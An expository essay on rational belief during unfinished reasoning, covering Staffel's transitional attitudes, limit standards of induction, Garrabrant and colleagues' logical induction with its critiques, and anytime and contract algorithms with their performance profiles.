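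This has an awkward result when a reasoner stops too soon. If a buzzer interrupts the reasoner after fourteen divisions, its 91% credence is transitional and rational. But if the reasoner decides that fourteen are enough, the 91% is terminal, and on the strict version of pro toto rationality it is irrational, because arithmetic already rules out 2,491 being prime. Yet the credence fits the work equally well in both cases. The mistake was the decision to stop, and it seems wrong to also count it against the credence. Staffel has since taken up the question of stopping in a forthcoming article, "Humble Reasoning: When can I stop?", which argues that a very natural view of intellectually humble deliberation leads to an infinite regress.

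A rival theory keeps a single standard, on the assumption that reasoning produces new evidence. On this view, the truth table gives Una evidence she didn't have before, so her credence can change under the ordinary rules. Staffel objects that this removes the distinction between having evidence and seeing what it shows. Fletcher could no longer correctly say that she first thought the evidence incriminated Fred and then realised that it didn't.

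*Suspension in Inquiry* adds a regress argument. Suppose you are justified in believing something only if you see that your total evidence supports it. If seeing this is itself new evidence, it adds to your total, and you must then see that the larger total supports the belief. Seeing that adds to the total again, and so on without end. Staffel argues that every way of blocking the regress either makes the theory of justification implausible or leaves the rival unable to explain why Fletcher may be agnostic about the gardener.

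She considers a more modest proposal from the philosopher Brian Weatherson, who thinks that we need extra evidence only for inferences that aren't obvious, and that we get it by reasoning our way to intermediate results. She replies that Fletcher may not need any intermediate result, because the answer could become obvious as soon as she thinks of the right facts together. This reply works for some detectives but is less convincing for calculation. A reasoner has to work out the remainder when 2,491 is divided by 43, which is an intermediate result. A single standard may be enough for cases like that.

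An anonymous reviewer suggested to Staffel another way to keep one standard, which is to appeal to how confident reasoners are in their own credences. On this view, Fletcher holds back because she doubts that 90% is the right response to her evidence. Staffel answers with a dilemma. If Fletcher is confident that 90% is right, it is unclear why she keeps deliberating and won't act. If she thinks it is wrong, she is *akratic*, meaning she holds an opinion she considers unjustified.

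The argument leaves out another reason to hold back. Fletcher could be sure that 90% is the right credence for now and still expect another hour's thought to change it. If waiting would do little harm compared with arresting an innocent man, she should keep thinking. This explanation compares the consequences of acting and waiting, so it doesn't need a second kind of attitude, though it still needs some standard by which 90% is right for now.

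### When a reasoner loses confidence in its own reasoning

Staffel applies the theory mainly to *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well you have reasoned. For example, Claire and Mallory split a lunch bill and add a 20% tip. Claire works out that each owes $25, and Mallory gets $27. They are equally good at arithmetic, so each has reason to suspect a mistake. Claire is right, but she can't know this until she checks.

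Philosophers have given Claire three kinds of advice. Defenders of *steadfast* views tell her to stick to $25 because the bill supports it, which means ignoring a good sign that she may be wrong. *Conciliationists* tell her to lower her confidence, which means taking $27 seriously even though the bill rules it out. *Level-splitters* tell her to go on believing $25 while believing she isn't justified in doing so, which is akratic. Paul Silva concluded that no attitude open to her is doxastically justified, because the disagreement undermines her basis for $25 and the bill doesn't support anything else.

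Staffel accepts this for terminal attitudes only. On her "unmooring" view, the disagreement moves Claire from her conclusion back to the middle of her reasoning. She can then rationally divide her confidence equally between $25 and $27, perhaps keeping a little for the possibility that both are wrong, and redo the sum. She couldn't rationally end her reasoning with her confidence divided this way, because she knows that the sum has one correct answer and that she can find it. A conciliationist might recommend the same credences, but they don't conflict with the steadfast idea that the bill determines which conclusion is justified.

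How far back a reasoner goes depends on which steps have become doubtful. Sam, a detective, has correctly concluded that Lucy stole some jewels when a colleague reminds him that he often makes mistakes when he is short of sleep. If he trusts his reasoning up to the point where two suspects were left, and thinks the rest was no better than guessing, he should assign each suspect a 50% probability of guilt. He should then sleep before thinking again, since doing so while tired would waste effort. If the restaurant cancels the bill, Claire need not think again and can leave her question unsettled.

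Pollock would treat the colleague's warning as an undercutting defeater, which leaves Sam without a justified belief that Lucy is the thief. On Staffel's view, Sam also loses that conclusion, but he has credences to use if he has to act before he can sleep. With a 50% credence that Lucy is the thief, he might reasonably ask her not to leave town, but he shouldn't arrest her.

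## Standards of rationality that apply only in the limit

### Two reasoners with the same ending

Suppose two reasoners test whether 2,491 is prime. The first reports the calibrated credence that it is prime, which starts at 10% and reaches 91% after fourteen divisions. The second reports 1% until it has done all fifteen divisions, regardless of the earlier results, and then reports the answer. Both end at the correct credence of 0%.

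On this number, the second reasoner's 1% is closer to the truth than anything the first reports before the last division, but only by luck. Suppose both follow the same policy for all 100 integers from 2,401 to 2,500. Until the last division, the second reasoner gives each of the ten primes a credence of 1%, so its total squared error stays at 9.81, while the first reasoner's falls from 9.0 to 0.9. The second reasoner would also lose money if it had to bet early. After fourteen divisions, ten of the 11 remaining integers are prime, but it would still be willing to sell, for 2 cents each, 11 tickets that pay $1 if their integer is prime. It would collect 22 cents and pay out $10.

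A *limit standard* judges a reasoner only by what its beliefs eventually become. Pollock's i.d.e.-adequacy is one example. Both reasoners settle on the truth about every integer, so by a limit standard they are equally good.

A sequence of credences *converges* to a value if, for any margin you choose, there is a stage after which every credence is within that margin of the value. Replacing the first thousand credences, or the first trillion, with random numbers doesn't change the value the sequence converges to, though the sequence may take longer to come within a given margin. So no limit standard constrains any finite initial stretch of beliefs, and a reasoner that stops never gets beyond such a stretch.

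Good interim beliefs don't require convergence either. A reasoner that gave excellent credences for a trillion stages and nonsense forever after would fail any sensible limit standard, but this wouldn't harm anyone who consulted it during the first trillion stages. Limit standards do rule out a reasoner that never corrects its mistakes, such as one that does no divisions and leaves its credence that 2,491 is prime at 10% forever.

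### The problem of the short run

Philosophers ran into this difficulty while arguing about induction, the practice of inferring what we haven't observed from what we have. Reichenbach, in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, agreed with Hume that nobody can show induction to be reliable, either by deduction or by induction itself. He defended it on practical grounds, comparing us to a patient who will die without an operation. The operation may fail, but it is the patient's only hope.

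Suppose you want to know what fraction of an endless series of coin tosses will land heads. Reichenbach's rule is to use the fraction observed so far as your estimate and keep updating it. If the fraction has a limit, your estimate will eventually come within any given margin of it and stay there, because that is what having a limit means. If there is no limit, no method can find one. So you lose nothing by using the rule, and you may succeed. Shaffer (2017), in *Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction*, restates the argument in terms of decision theory, partly using the minimax principle, which favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

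But infinitely many other rules come with the same guarantee. One is to estimate 1% for the first billion tosses, whatever happens, and use the observed fraction after that. Reichenbach knew about such alternatives and preferred his own rule for its simplicity. His argument also doesn't establish how many tosses are enough. It concerns only eventual success, which may come too late for the patient on the operating table.

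The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, a former student of Reichenbach, called this the problem of the short run. In *The short run* (1955), he complained that it had received surprisingly little attention, although the whole significance of probability theory depends on solving it. Without a solution, we can't say why knowing probabilities is useful or why we should consider them in practical decisions.

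Salmon credited Charles Peirce with being the first to see how hard the problem is. In Peirce's best-known example, a man must draw one card from either of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and one black card, and the other has 25 black cards and one red card. A red card brings him eternal happiness and a black card everlasting misery. He should obviously choose the mostly red pack, but he will draw only once, so a fact about what would happen over endless draws doesn't explain why he should. Peirce drew the demanding conclusion that a rational person has to care about an unlimited community and not just about their own fate.

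A reasoner that stops after fourteen divisions is in a better position than one that relies on a limit, because its credence of 10/11 comes from counting particular integers and doesn't depend on how an infinite series turns out. Peirce's difficulty remains, since the reasoner is betting on 2,491 alone. But it has a guarantee about a finite group at the stage it has reached, which Reichenbach's argument can't provide.

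### Computation in the limit

In 1965, E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam each published an account of what a machine can compute if it is allowed to change its answer. A procedure computes something *in the limit* if it gives a series of answers, changes its answer only a finite number of times, and settles on the right one. It doesn't have to signal that it has made its last change.

This makes some impossible problems look easy. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop, but a procedure can do this in the limit. It starts with the answer "never stops", runs the program, and switches to "stops" if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once and always ends on the right one. But after a million steps, it gives the same answer for a program that will run forever as for one that will stop on the next step. Putnam observed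 that someone who always trusts the latest answer will make only finitely many mistakes, but can't be sure at any point that the latest answer is correct.

A method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting any sequence of 0s and 1s has the same weakness. It uses what is now usually called a universal prior, in which the probability of a string *x* is the chance that a computer capable of running any program will print output beginning with *x* when its program is chosen by coin tosses. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the method as giving some probability to every sequence a computer could produce, giving more to simpler ones, and predicting at least as well as any computable method, apart from a constant amount of error.

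You can approximate this number by running more and more programs for longer and longer. Whenever one of them prints *x*, you add the chance that coin tosses would have produced that program, which is 1/2^*L* if it takes *L* tosses. The total never falls, and it converges to the true value. But you can't compute a bound on the remaining error that shrinks to zero. If you could, you could find the prior to any accuracy by waiting until the bound was small enough, and the prior is uncomputable. You can compute cruder bounds, for example from the fact that a probability can't exceed 1, but they never shrink to zero. A program that has run for a billion steps without printing anything may still print *x*, and you have no general way to rule this out.

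The predictions are harder to approximate than the prior. To find the probability that the next digit is a 1, you divide the prior probability of *x* followed by 1 by the prior probability of *x*. Both numbers can rise as the approximation improves, so their ratio can rise or fall, and an interim prediction is not even a lower bound on the final one.

### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a computable standard that would also cover beliefs on the way to the limit. Their proposal, *logical induction*, treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. On each day *n*, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a credence of 50%. The reasoner has to buy and sell shares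 at the prices it sets.

A *deductive process* supplies a growing list of proved sentences. In the standard example, the list on day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner has to set sensible prices for sentences that aren't on the list yet.

*Traders* are programs designed to profit from its mistakes. Each day, a trader produces a rule for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day's. The rule must be continuous, so a tiny change in price can't cause a sudden jump in the number of shares traded. A trader is *efficiently computable* if the time it takes to produce its rule for day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

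Many of a trader's shares will be in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues value them under every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the proved sentences and the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". They call the resulting values the trader's *plausible* net worth. A trader *exploits* the market if its plausible net worth, over all days, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a reasoner that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

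For example, suppose the reasoner keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. The trader has a limited sum at risk until the deductive process proves the sentence. After that, the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, and so exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B separately. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, every plausible labelling makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least $10 together, whichever sentence is true. If the reasoner keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase indefinitely.

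The reasoner that reports 1% for every prime would fail the criterion, but only if it never improved. Suppose it faces new numbers every day and always prices "this number is prime" at 1 cent. A trader could run a fast primality test, buy shares in the primes, and make 99 cents on each. If the reasoner keeps pricing this way for a trillion days and then corrects its prices, the trader's profit is large but finite, and the reasoner may still satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove more generally that changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether a market is a logical inductor. They note that a logical inductor could set every price to 0 on the 23rd day and still be one.

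### How the algorithm keeps traders from winning

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion, with three main parts.

*MarketMaker* is given a single trader's rule for the day and sets prices in response. Suppose the trader orders 10 × (0.80 − *p*) shares of a sentence when the price is *p* dollars. It buys below 80 cents and sells above. At 80 cents it doesn't trade, so MarketMaker can set that price and the trader makes no money.

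With many sentences, the trader's order for one may depend on the prices of all the others. MarketMaker considers adjusting each price by adding the number of shares the trader would order, with a floor of $0 and a ceiling of $1. Because the trader's rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys a sentence only if it costs $1 and sells one only if it costs $0, so it can't gain, whichever sentences turn out to be true. MarketMaker searches for fractions close enough to these prices to keep the trader's gain on day *n* to at most 1/2^*n* dollars, which limits its total gain over all days to $1.

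The restriction to continuous rules also deals with the paradox raised by sentences like "Today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it was 50 cents or more, it would trade at every price. A continuous rule that switches from buying to selling must include a price at which the trader does neither. For a sequence of such sentences, a logical inductor learns to set prices so close to 50 cents that efficient traders can't predict which side of 50 cents the prices will fall on.

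*Budgeter* scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than a fixed budget in any plausible labelling. *TradingFirm* combines many budgeted traders into one. It works from a list that includes every efficiently computable trader, and on day *n* it uses the first *n*. It runs trader *k* with every whole-dollar budget *b* and multiplies the resulting orders by 1/2^(*k*+*b*), so traders further down the list count for less.

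If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the firm could too, because it receives a fixed share of that trader's winnings and its other traders can lose only a limited amount. But MarketMaker sets prices so that the firm can't make more than $1. So no trader on the list can exploit the market.

The algorithm is extremely slow because it finds its prices by trying possible sets of beliefs one by one. It also can't be directed at a particular question. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors aren't meant for practical use.

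### Learning before the proof arrives

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) separates the properties a logical inductor has in the limit from its ability to outpace deduction. The table lists some of the main results of each type.

| Property | Guarantee | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of each sentence settles towards a single value. | In the limit |
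| Coherence | The final prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at $1 and refutable sentences at $0. | In the limit |
| Non-dogmatism | A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute ends up strictly between $0 and $1. | In the limit |
| Provability induction | In any list of theorems that a program can write out efficiently, the *n*th has a price near $1 by day *n*. | For all large enough *n* |
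| Learning of frequencies | In a list that no efficient method can predict, the *n*th sentence has a price near the overall rate of truth by day *n*. | For all large enough *n* |
| No expected net update | The price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* is close to the price the reasoner expects it to have later. | For all large enough *n* |

Prices converge because a price that swung between 40 and 60 cents forever would let a trader buy low and sell high without end.

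A reasoner can get theorems right in the limit just by giving every sentence a credence of 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof turns up. Garrabrant and colleagues are more interested in what they call learning in a *timely manner*. A reasoner assigns probability *p* to a list of sentences in a timely manner if its credence in the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches *p* as *n* grows.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. For each input *n*, running the program proves it, but that may take far more than *n* days. A logical inductor nevertheless learns to price "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" near $1 by day *n*. Otherwise a trader could keep buying shares in these claims at a discount, wait for the proofs, and make unlimited profits. It also learns to make the prices of the three possible outputs add up to about $1, so its interim beliefs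 are consistent with each other even if it can't yet predict which output is right.

Distant digits of π show how the two types of guarantee differ. Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that Ack(4, 4) is already too large to write out. Their *n*th sentence is "The Ack(*n*, *n*)th digit of π is a 7", which is easy to write down but extremely hard to check. If no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a group of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten, a logical inductor will learn to price the *n*th sentence at about 10 cents by day *n*.

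The proof again relies on a trader. If the price fell below 8 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy shares at those prices. About one share in ten would eventually pay $1, for an average gain of at least 2 cents a share. By never holding more than one unresolved share, the trader would keep its risk small while its profits grew without limit. So a typical sentence in the list has a price near 10 cents for a very long time, and then the price moves to $0 or $1 once the digit is known. The limit properties concern only this final price, whereas timely learning concerns the long period before it, when someone might need to use the belief.

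This improves on a bare limit standard, but a reasoner that stops early still can't rely on it. The guarantee holds only "for all large enough *n*", and the definition doesn't limit how large that is. A logical inductor could assign 90% probability to each of the first trillion sentences about π and still satisfy every property in the table. The timely guarantees also don't apply to a single sentence such as "2,491 is prime", because they concern infinite lists of sentences.

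Calibration is subject to a similar qualification. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that among the sentences to which a logical inductor gives a probability of about 80%, the fraction that are true tends to 80%, provided that the fraction converges. In their example where it needn't converge, sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the sentences in each cluster are all true if a particular distant digit of π is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But the tenth cluster contains a billion sentences, which is 90% of all those so far. If its digit is even, at least 90% of the sentences the reasoner held at 50% were true. If the next digit is odd, at least 90% of the running total will be false. The reasoner's probabilities were right, but its record looks badly calibrated at almost any point where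 someone might check it. Garrabrant and colleagues can rule out such a bias in the long run only on subsequences where the reasoner can learn how its earlier predictions turned out before making the next one.

The last property in the table bears on how a reasoner should regard its own unfinished work. Like Staffel's deliberators, a logical inductor learns to trust its later beliefs more than its current ones, but it doesn't expect them to be higher or lower on average. If it expected tomorrow's credence to be higher, it would raise today's. It can therefore have a credence of 10% in a sentence about π while expecting a 10% chance that this credence will rise to 100% and a 90% chance that it will fall to 0%.

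### Why nobody can compute how long to wait

It would help to know how long to run a logical inductor before trusting its credence in a given sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give this running time for every sentence if the axioms are strong enough to describe computer programs.

Suppose such a function existed. You give it a sentence and a margin, and it returns a day after which the price is always within that margin of its final value. You could then determine whether any sentence is provable by running two searches side by side:

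1. Look for a proof of the sentence.
2. Go through smaller and smaller margins, such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. For each one, look for a day later than the one the function returned on which the price is still below $1 by at least that margin.

If the sentence is provable, its final price is $1. The first search finds a proof, and the second finds nothing, because after the stated day the price is always within the margin of $1. If the sentence isn't provable, the first search never succeeds. But the sentence's final price is below $1, by non-dogmatism if the axioms leave the question open and by coherence if they refute the sentence, so the second search succeeds once the margin is small enough. One of the two searches always succeeds, so you learn whether the sentence is provable. No procedure can do this for every sentence, so the function can't exist.

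The result applies to every logical inductor, however well it is programmed. The same argument works against a crude reasoner that assigns every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof, because a computable waiting time would again let us determine which sentences have proofs. The difficulty therefore comes from trying to settle every provable sentence of a rich language, not from the market algorithm in particular. A reasoner that only tests whether numbers are prime can avoid it, because we can calculate in advance how many divisions are enough.

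### Is convergence worth having?

A critic posting on a research forum as IAFF User 240 argued that the logical induction criterion is too weak to pick out good reasoners. The criterion prevents a trader from making unlimited profits by exploiting a reasoner's mistake, but doesn't limit how long the reasoner takes to correct it. The reasoner more or less fixes each such mistake by some day, but there may be no day by which it has fixed all or even most of them. On day *n*, the algorithm uses only the first *n* traders, and infinitely many others have had no influence yet. Meeting the criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that a reasoner has fixed any particular mistake by today.

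The critic compares two ways of finding where a smooth function equals zero. One is Newton's method, which uses the function's slope at each guess to find a better guess. The other is to test every fraction in some arbitrary order. Both converge under suitable conditions, the second because some fraction lies as close as you like to the answer. To find the square root of 2, Newton's method starting from 1 gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, which is correct to within about two millionths. The other method might test a billion fractions before reaching one that close. A proof of convergence leaves out this difference in speed, which would appear in a *performance profile*, a record of the expected quality of an algorithm's answer for each amount of computing time.

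Suppose someone changed the algorithm so that TradingFirm stopped adding traders after the first 10^100. The algorithm would lose its guarantee against every later trader, and with it most of the theorems about the algorithm. But it would set exactly the same prices for the first 10^100 days, so how good those prices are can't depend on the lost guarantees.

Defenders can reply that it is unreasonable to demand that a reasoner fix every mistake by a set date. For any distant digit of π, there are ten possible traders, each with a different answer written into its program. If the reasoner charges about 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the answer is right, one of these traders will multiply its money by ten. With a hundred such digits, some trader will have every digit right and multiply its money by 10^100. A reasoner could prevent this only by already knowing the digits. Ordinary learning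 from experience has the same limitation, since nobody can use it to tell two hypotheses apart until their predictions differ.

A more modest demand is to limit how much each trader can win, and the published algorithm already does this on every day, not just in the limit. MarketMaker caps the firm's total profit at $1. After TradingFirm scales down their orders, the other budgeted traders in the firm can lose at most $2 in total. So the scaled-down profit of trader *k* with budget *b* can't exceed $3, and its full profit can't exceed 3 × 2^(*k*+*b*) dollars.

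Suppose the tenth trader on the list has a budget of $1 and buys a share in a theorem whenever the price is below 90 cents. It can never win more than $6,144, and it makes at least 10 cents on each purchase, so the reasoner can make the mistake of pricing a theorem that low at most 61,440 times. Learning theorists call such a limit a *mistake bound*. It limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen, so the last one could come in a million years.

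If you have to stop the reasoner on some day, how much a mistake bound helps depends on how you choose the day. Suppose the deductive process proves each theorem the day after the trader can buy it, so every mistake counts against the total. If you stop on a random day in the first ten million, the chance of landing on one of the trader's 61,440 opportunities is about 0.6% at most. An opponent who knew the prices could always stop the reasoner on a day when it makes a mistake. The bound is also much weaker if proofs take years to arrive, because the trader has to wait for its money and the reasoner can misprice any number of other theorems in the meantime without adding to the count.

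The size of the bound also depends heavily on the order of the list. If short programs come first, a trader whose program is 20 bits long could be around the millionth entry, and its bound would have more than 300,000 digits. TradingFirm could instead weight traders by the length of their programs, which would reduce the limit on this trader's winnings to about $6 million. That is a good reason to prefer one logical inductor to another, but both meet the criterion. The critic is right that the mistake bound comes from the particular algorithm and that a different market could meet the criterion without it.

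The other main defence is that asymptotic results often come before practical ones. Garrabrant and colleagues point to Solomonoff's method, which nobody can run. Its idea of consulting many experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. They hope that letting programs bet against a shared set of beliefs will prove similarly useful. Their theorem also shows that a computable reasoner can have all these properties together, which was far less obvious than that testing every fraction will eventually work.

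This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't support any particular interim belief. The useful methods derived from Solomonoff's earned their reputation by predicting well after a finite amount of data, and a method derived from logical induction would have to do the same. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how a logical inductor's running time trades off against how quickly its prices converge. They also suggest a practical test, which is to choose a narrow subject and a collection of fast, simple traders, find approximately stable prices, and see whether the result learns to respect logical patterns.

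## Algorithms designed to be interrupted

Someone who has to act at a deadline needs to know how good an algorithm's answer will be at that moment, and a proof that the algorithm eventually converges doesn't show this. In the late 1980s, computer scientists working on robots and medical systems began designing algorithms for such deadlines.

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, so the robot has to classify each object after it comes into view and before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right. But objects arrive at irregular intervals and the belt may speed up, so the time available varies. Dean and Boddy wanted programs that could answer in a hurry but make use of any extra time, and they coined the name *anytime algorithm*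 for them.

Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, had made a similar case using intensive-care medicine. He complained that theorists assigned value only to a finished result, when a partial result often has some value too. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein then worked out how to build larger systems from anytime algorithms. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, notes that programmers had traditionally interrupted a program either to abandon it or to let something more urgent run. With anytime algorithms, they can also interrupt it because the answer is already good enough.

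### What makes an algorithm safe to stop

An algorithm designed to be interrupted needs a usable answer at every moment. In trial division, a reasoner that has found no divisor of 2,491 after fourteen divisions can't yet answer "prime" or "not prime". It can still give a usable answer if it turns the number of surviving integers into a credence after each step.

The designer also needs a way to measure the quality of an answer. Zilberstein lists three measures that have proved useful: how certain the answer is to be correct, how close it is to the exact answer, and how detailed it is. A designer who knows the right answers to some test problems can measure quality afterwards, though it is better if the program can measure it while running. A route planner can add up the length of its current route, but a reasoner can't tell how far its credence in 2,491 is from the truth without settling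 the question.

Quality shouldn't fall as the algorithm runs. This isn't automatic, as Lemons, Ruml and colleagues (2023), in *Triangle Search*, explain using *beam search*, which keeps only a fixed number of promising partial solutions at each stage. Keeping more of them takes longer but sometimes leads to a worse solution. Their own algorithm avoids this by holding on to the best complete solution it has found, which is possible because a program can compare the costs of two solutions. A reasoner can't do the same with two credences in 2,491, so trial division improves its answers only on average. (Language models that reason in writing don't always improve steadily either, as a later section describes.)

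Finally, the designer should know how much difference more time will make. Horvitz wants quality to change smoothly, so that losing a little time lowers quality only a little, a property he calls *graceful degradation*. He also distinguishes an approximation, which has a well-defined margin of error, from a heuristic, whose performance is uncertain.

Dean and Boddy show how a robot can use this knowledge to plan its time. If each extra second spent on an object improves the robot's answer by no more than the previous second did, the robot can work back from the last deadline, giving each small slice of time to whichever object still on the belt would gain most from it. With small enough slices, the schedule comes as close as you like to the best possible one. The robot must be able to pause work on a problem and resume it later with almost no lost time.

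### Measuring the returns to time

To build an algorithm's performance profile, you run it on many sample problems, record the quality of its answer at each moment, and average the results into a curve or table.

Lemons and colleagues did this for several search algorithms on puzzles such as sliding tiles and restacking blocks. They scored each solution by dividing the cost of the best known solution by the cost of the current one. If the best known solution takes 48 moves, a 60-move solution scores 0.8. A problem with no solution yet scores 0, so it still counts in the average. The column of total errors in the 2,491 example is also a simple profile.

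An algorithm may also do better with better inputs. Zilberstein therefore uses *conditional* performance profiles, which give the expected output quality for each combination of computing time and input quality. Suppose a program plans repairs from a diagnosis. Its designer could test it with diagnoses of several qualities and plot the plan's quality against planning time for each. The curves might show that a minute of planning gives a score of 0.8 with a good diagnosis, while even an hour gives no more than 0.4 with a poor one.

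### The cost of not knowing the deadline

Some algorithms produce better results with more time but aren't safe to stop without warning. A *contract algorithm* must be told its running time at the start and may have nothing useful if you stop it sooner. For example, a route planner given an hour might choose a detailed map that takes the full hour to search, and have no route after 50 minutes. An *interruptible algorithm* doesn't need to know its running time in advance. Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020) point out in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* that contract algorithms are nevertheless often easier to write and maintain.

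*Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) describes a general way, found by Russell and Zilberstein, to convert a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. You run the contract algorithm repeatedly, with running times of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. When you are interrupted, you return the answer from the longest run that has finished. The worst moment to be interrupted is just before a run ends, because you have spent the time but don't yet have its answer.

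| Interrupted just before time | Longest finished contract | Time divided by contract length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

In general, the contracts up to length 2^*k* take 2^(*k*+1) − 1 units of time in total. The next takes another 2^(*k*+1), so it ends at time 2^(*k*+2) − 1. Just before then, the longest finished contract has length 2^*k*, and the ratio is 4 − 1/2^*k*, which approaches 4 as *k* grows but never reaches it. The unfinished contract has used about half the time, and earlier contracts whose answers are now out of date have used about half of the rest.

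Someone who knew the deadline could have spent all the time on one run of the contract algorithm. The converted algorithm needs a processor four times as fast to guarantee an equally good answer. If quality starts at zero and each extra second adds no more than the last, a quarter of the time gives at least a quarter of the quality, and often much more.

Doubling is the best growth rate. If each contract is *a* times as long as the previous one, Angelopoulos and Kamali give the worst-case ratio as *a*²/(*a* − 1). This is 4 when *a* is 2, and 4.5 when *a* is 1.5 or 3. Slower growth wastes more time on old contracts, and faster growth wastes more on unfinished ones. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing, 1999) proved that no sequence on a single processor can beat 4. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented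 Algorithms* (2025), only doubling schedules achieve it, under very mild assumptions. The guarantee requires that nobody interrupts before the first contract could finish.

More processors reduce the penalty. Bernstein and colleagues assign contracts to *m* processors in turn, making each contract (*m* + 1)^(1/*m*) times as long as the one before. They prove that the best possible ratio is

(*m* + 1)^((*m*+1)/*m*) / *m*.

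This gives 4 for one processor, about 2.6 for two, 2.1 for three and 1.4 for ten. The comparison is with a single processor that knew the deadline, so ten processors do ten times as much computing but guarantee a finished contract about 70% as long as the single processor could have run.

A rough idea of the deadline also helps. For example, a hospital may expect to consult a diagnostic system just before a scheduled operation. Angelopoulos and Kamali scale the doubling schedule so that one contract ends at the predicted time. The ratio is then 2 if the prediction is correct and at most 4 if it is wrong. But an interruption even slightly early raises the ratio to about 4, because the longest contract hasn't finished. Aiming to finish 10% early protects against errors of up to that size and raises the ratio for a correct prediction only to about 2.2. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic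 Settings* (2025) extends the method to predictions that change while the system is running.

### Dividing time between diagnosis and repair

Many systems pass the answer from one anytime algorithm to another, so they have to decide how long to run each. Zilberstein gives the example of an automated system that diagnoses a fault and then plans a treatment. Suppose the total time is *t*, diagnosis gets *x* of it, and the two performance profiles are

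*Q*₁ = 1 − e^(−λ₁*x*) and *Q*₂ = 1 − e^(−λ₂(*t*−*x*)).

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how quickly each component improves. If the quality of the whole system is the sum *Q*₁ + *Q*₂, it is highest when an extra second would be worth the same to both components. This happens when

*x* = (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂*t*) / (λ₁ + λ₂).

Suppose λ₁ is 0.5 per minute and λ₂ is 1 per minute, so treatment planning improves twice as fast as diagnosis. With four minutes available, diagnosis should get about 2 minutes 12 seconds. With one minute, it should get only 12 seconds. With 30 seconds, the formula gives a negative number, so diagnosis should get no time.

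That is an odd way to run a repair system, since a treatment for an unknown fault is unlikely to work. The problem is the assumption that the qualities can be added together. A conditional profile can represent how treatment depends on diagnosis. For example, if the quality of the whole system is *Q*₁ × *Q*₂, it is zero without a diagnosis.

| Total time | Time for diagnosis if qualities add | Time for diagnosis if qualities multiply |
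|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 1 minute | 12 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 4 minutes | 2 minutes 12 seconds | 2 minutes 19 seconds |

The two assumptions give similar advice when there is plenty of time, but very different advice when there is little.

Larger systems are harder to plan. Zilberstein reports that finding the best way to divide time among components is NP-complete in general, which means no known method is fast on every large system. Planning becomes manageable if no intermediate result feeds into more than one component, better inputs always give better outputs, and each component has only a few inputs. A designer can then work out the best profile for each component in turn. Zilberstein also considers systems that monitor their own progress and revise the plan as they run, which the next section covers.

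Even separate problems can be difficult to schedule together. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) describes a company that can save money by improving the delivery routes of several fleets. With five hours to plan, it can save at most 2.5 units, for example by spending three hours on the first fleet and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all six on the third. If it starts work on the first two fleets and then learns that it has a sixth hour, it can no longer save 4. Deciding how to divide the time is computationally hard even if the company can predict exactly how much it would save by spending any given amount of time on each fleet.

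### What an average leaves out

A profile describes how an algorithm has performed on a group of problems, and the current problem may be different. After fourteen divisions in the 2,491 example, the profile gives strong reason to expect a good answer, but the reasoner is 91% confident in a false conclusion.

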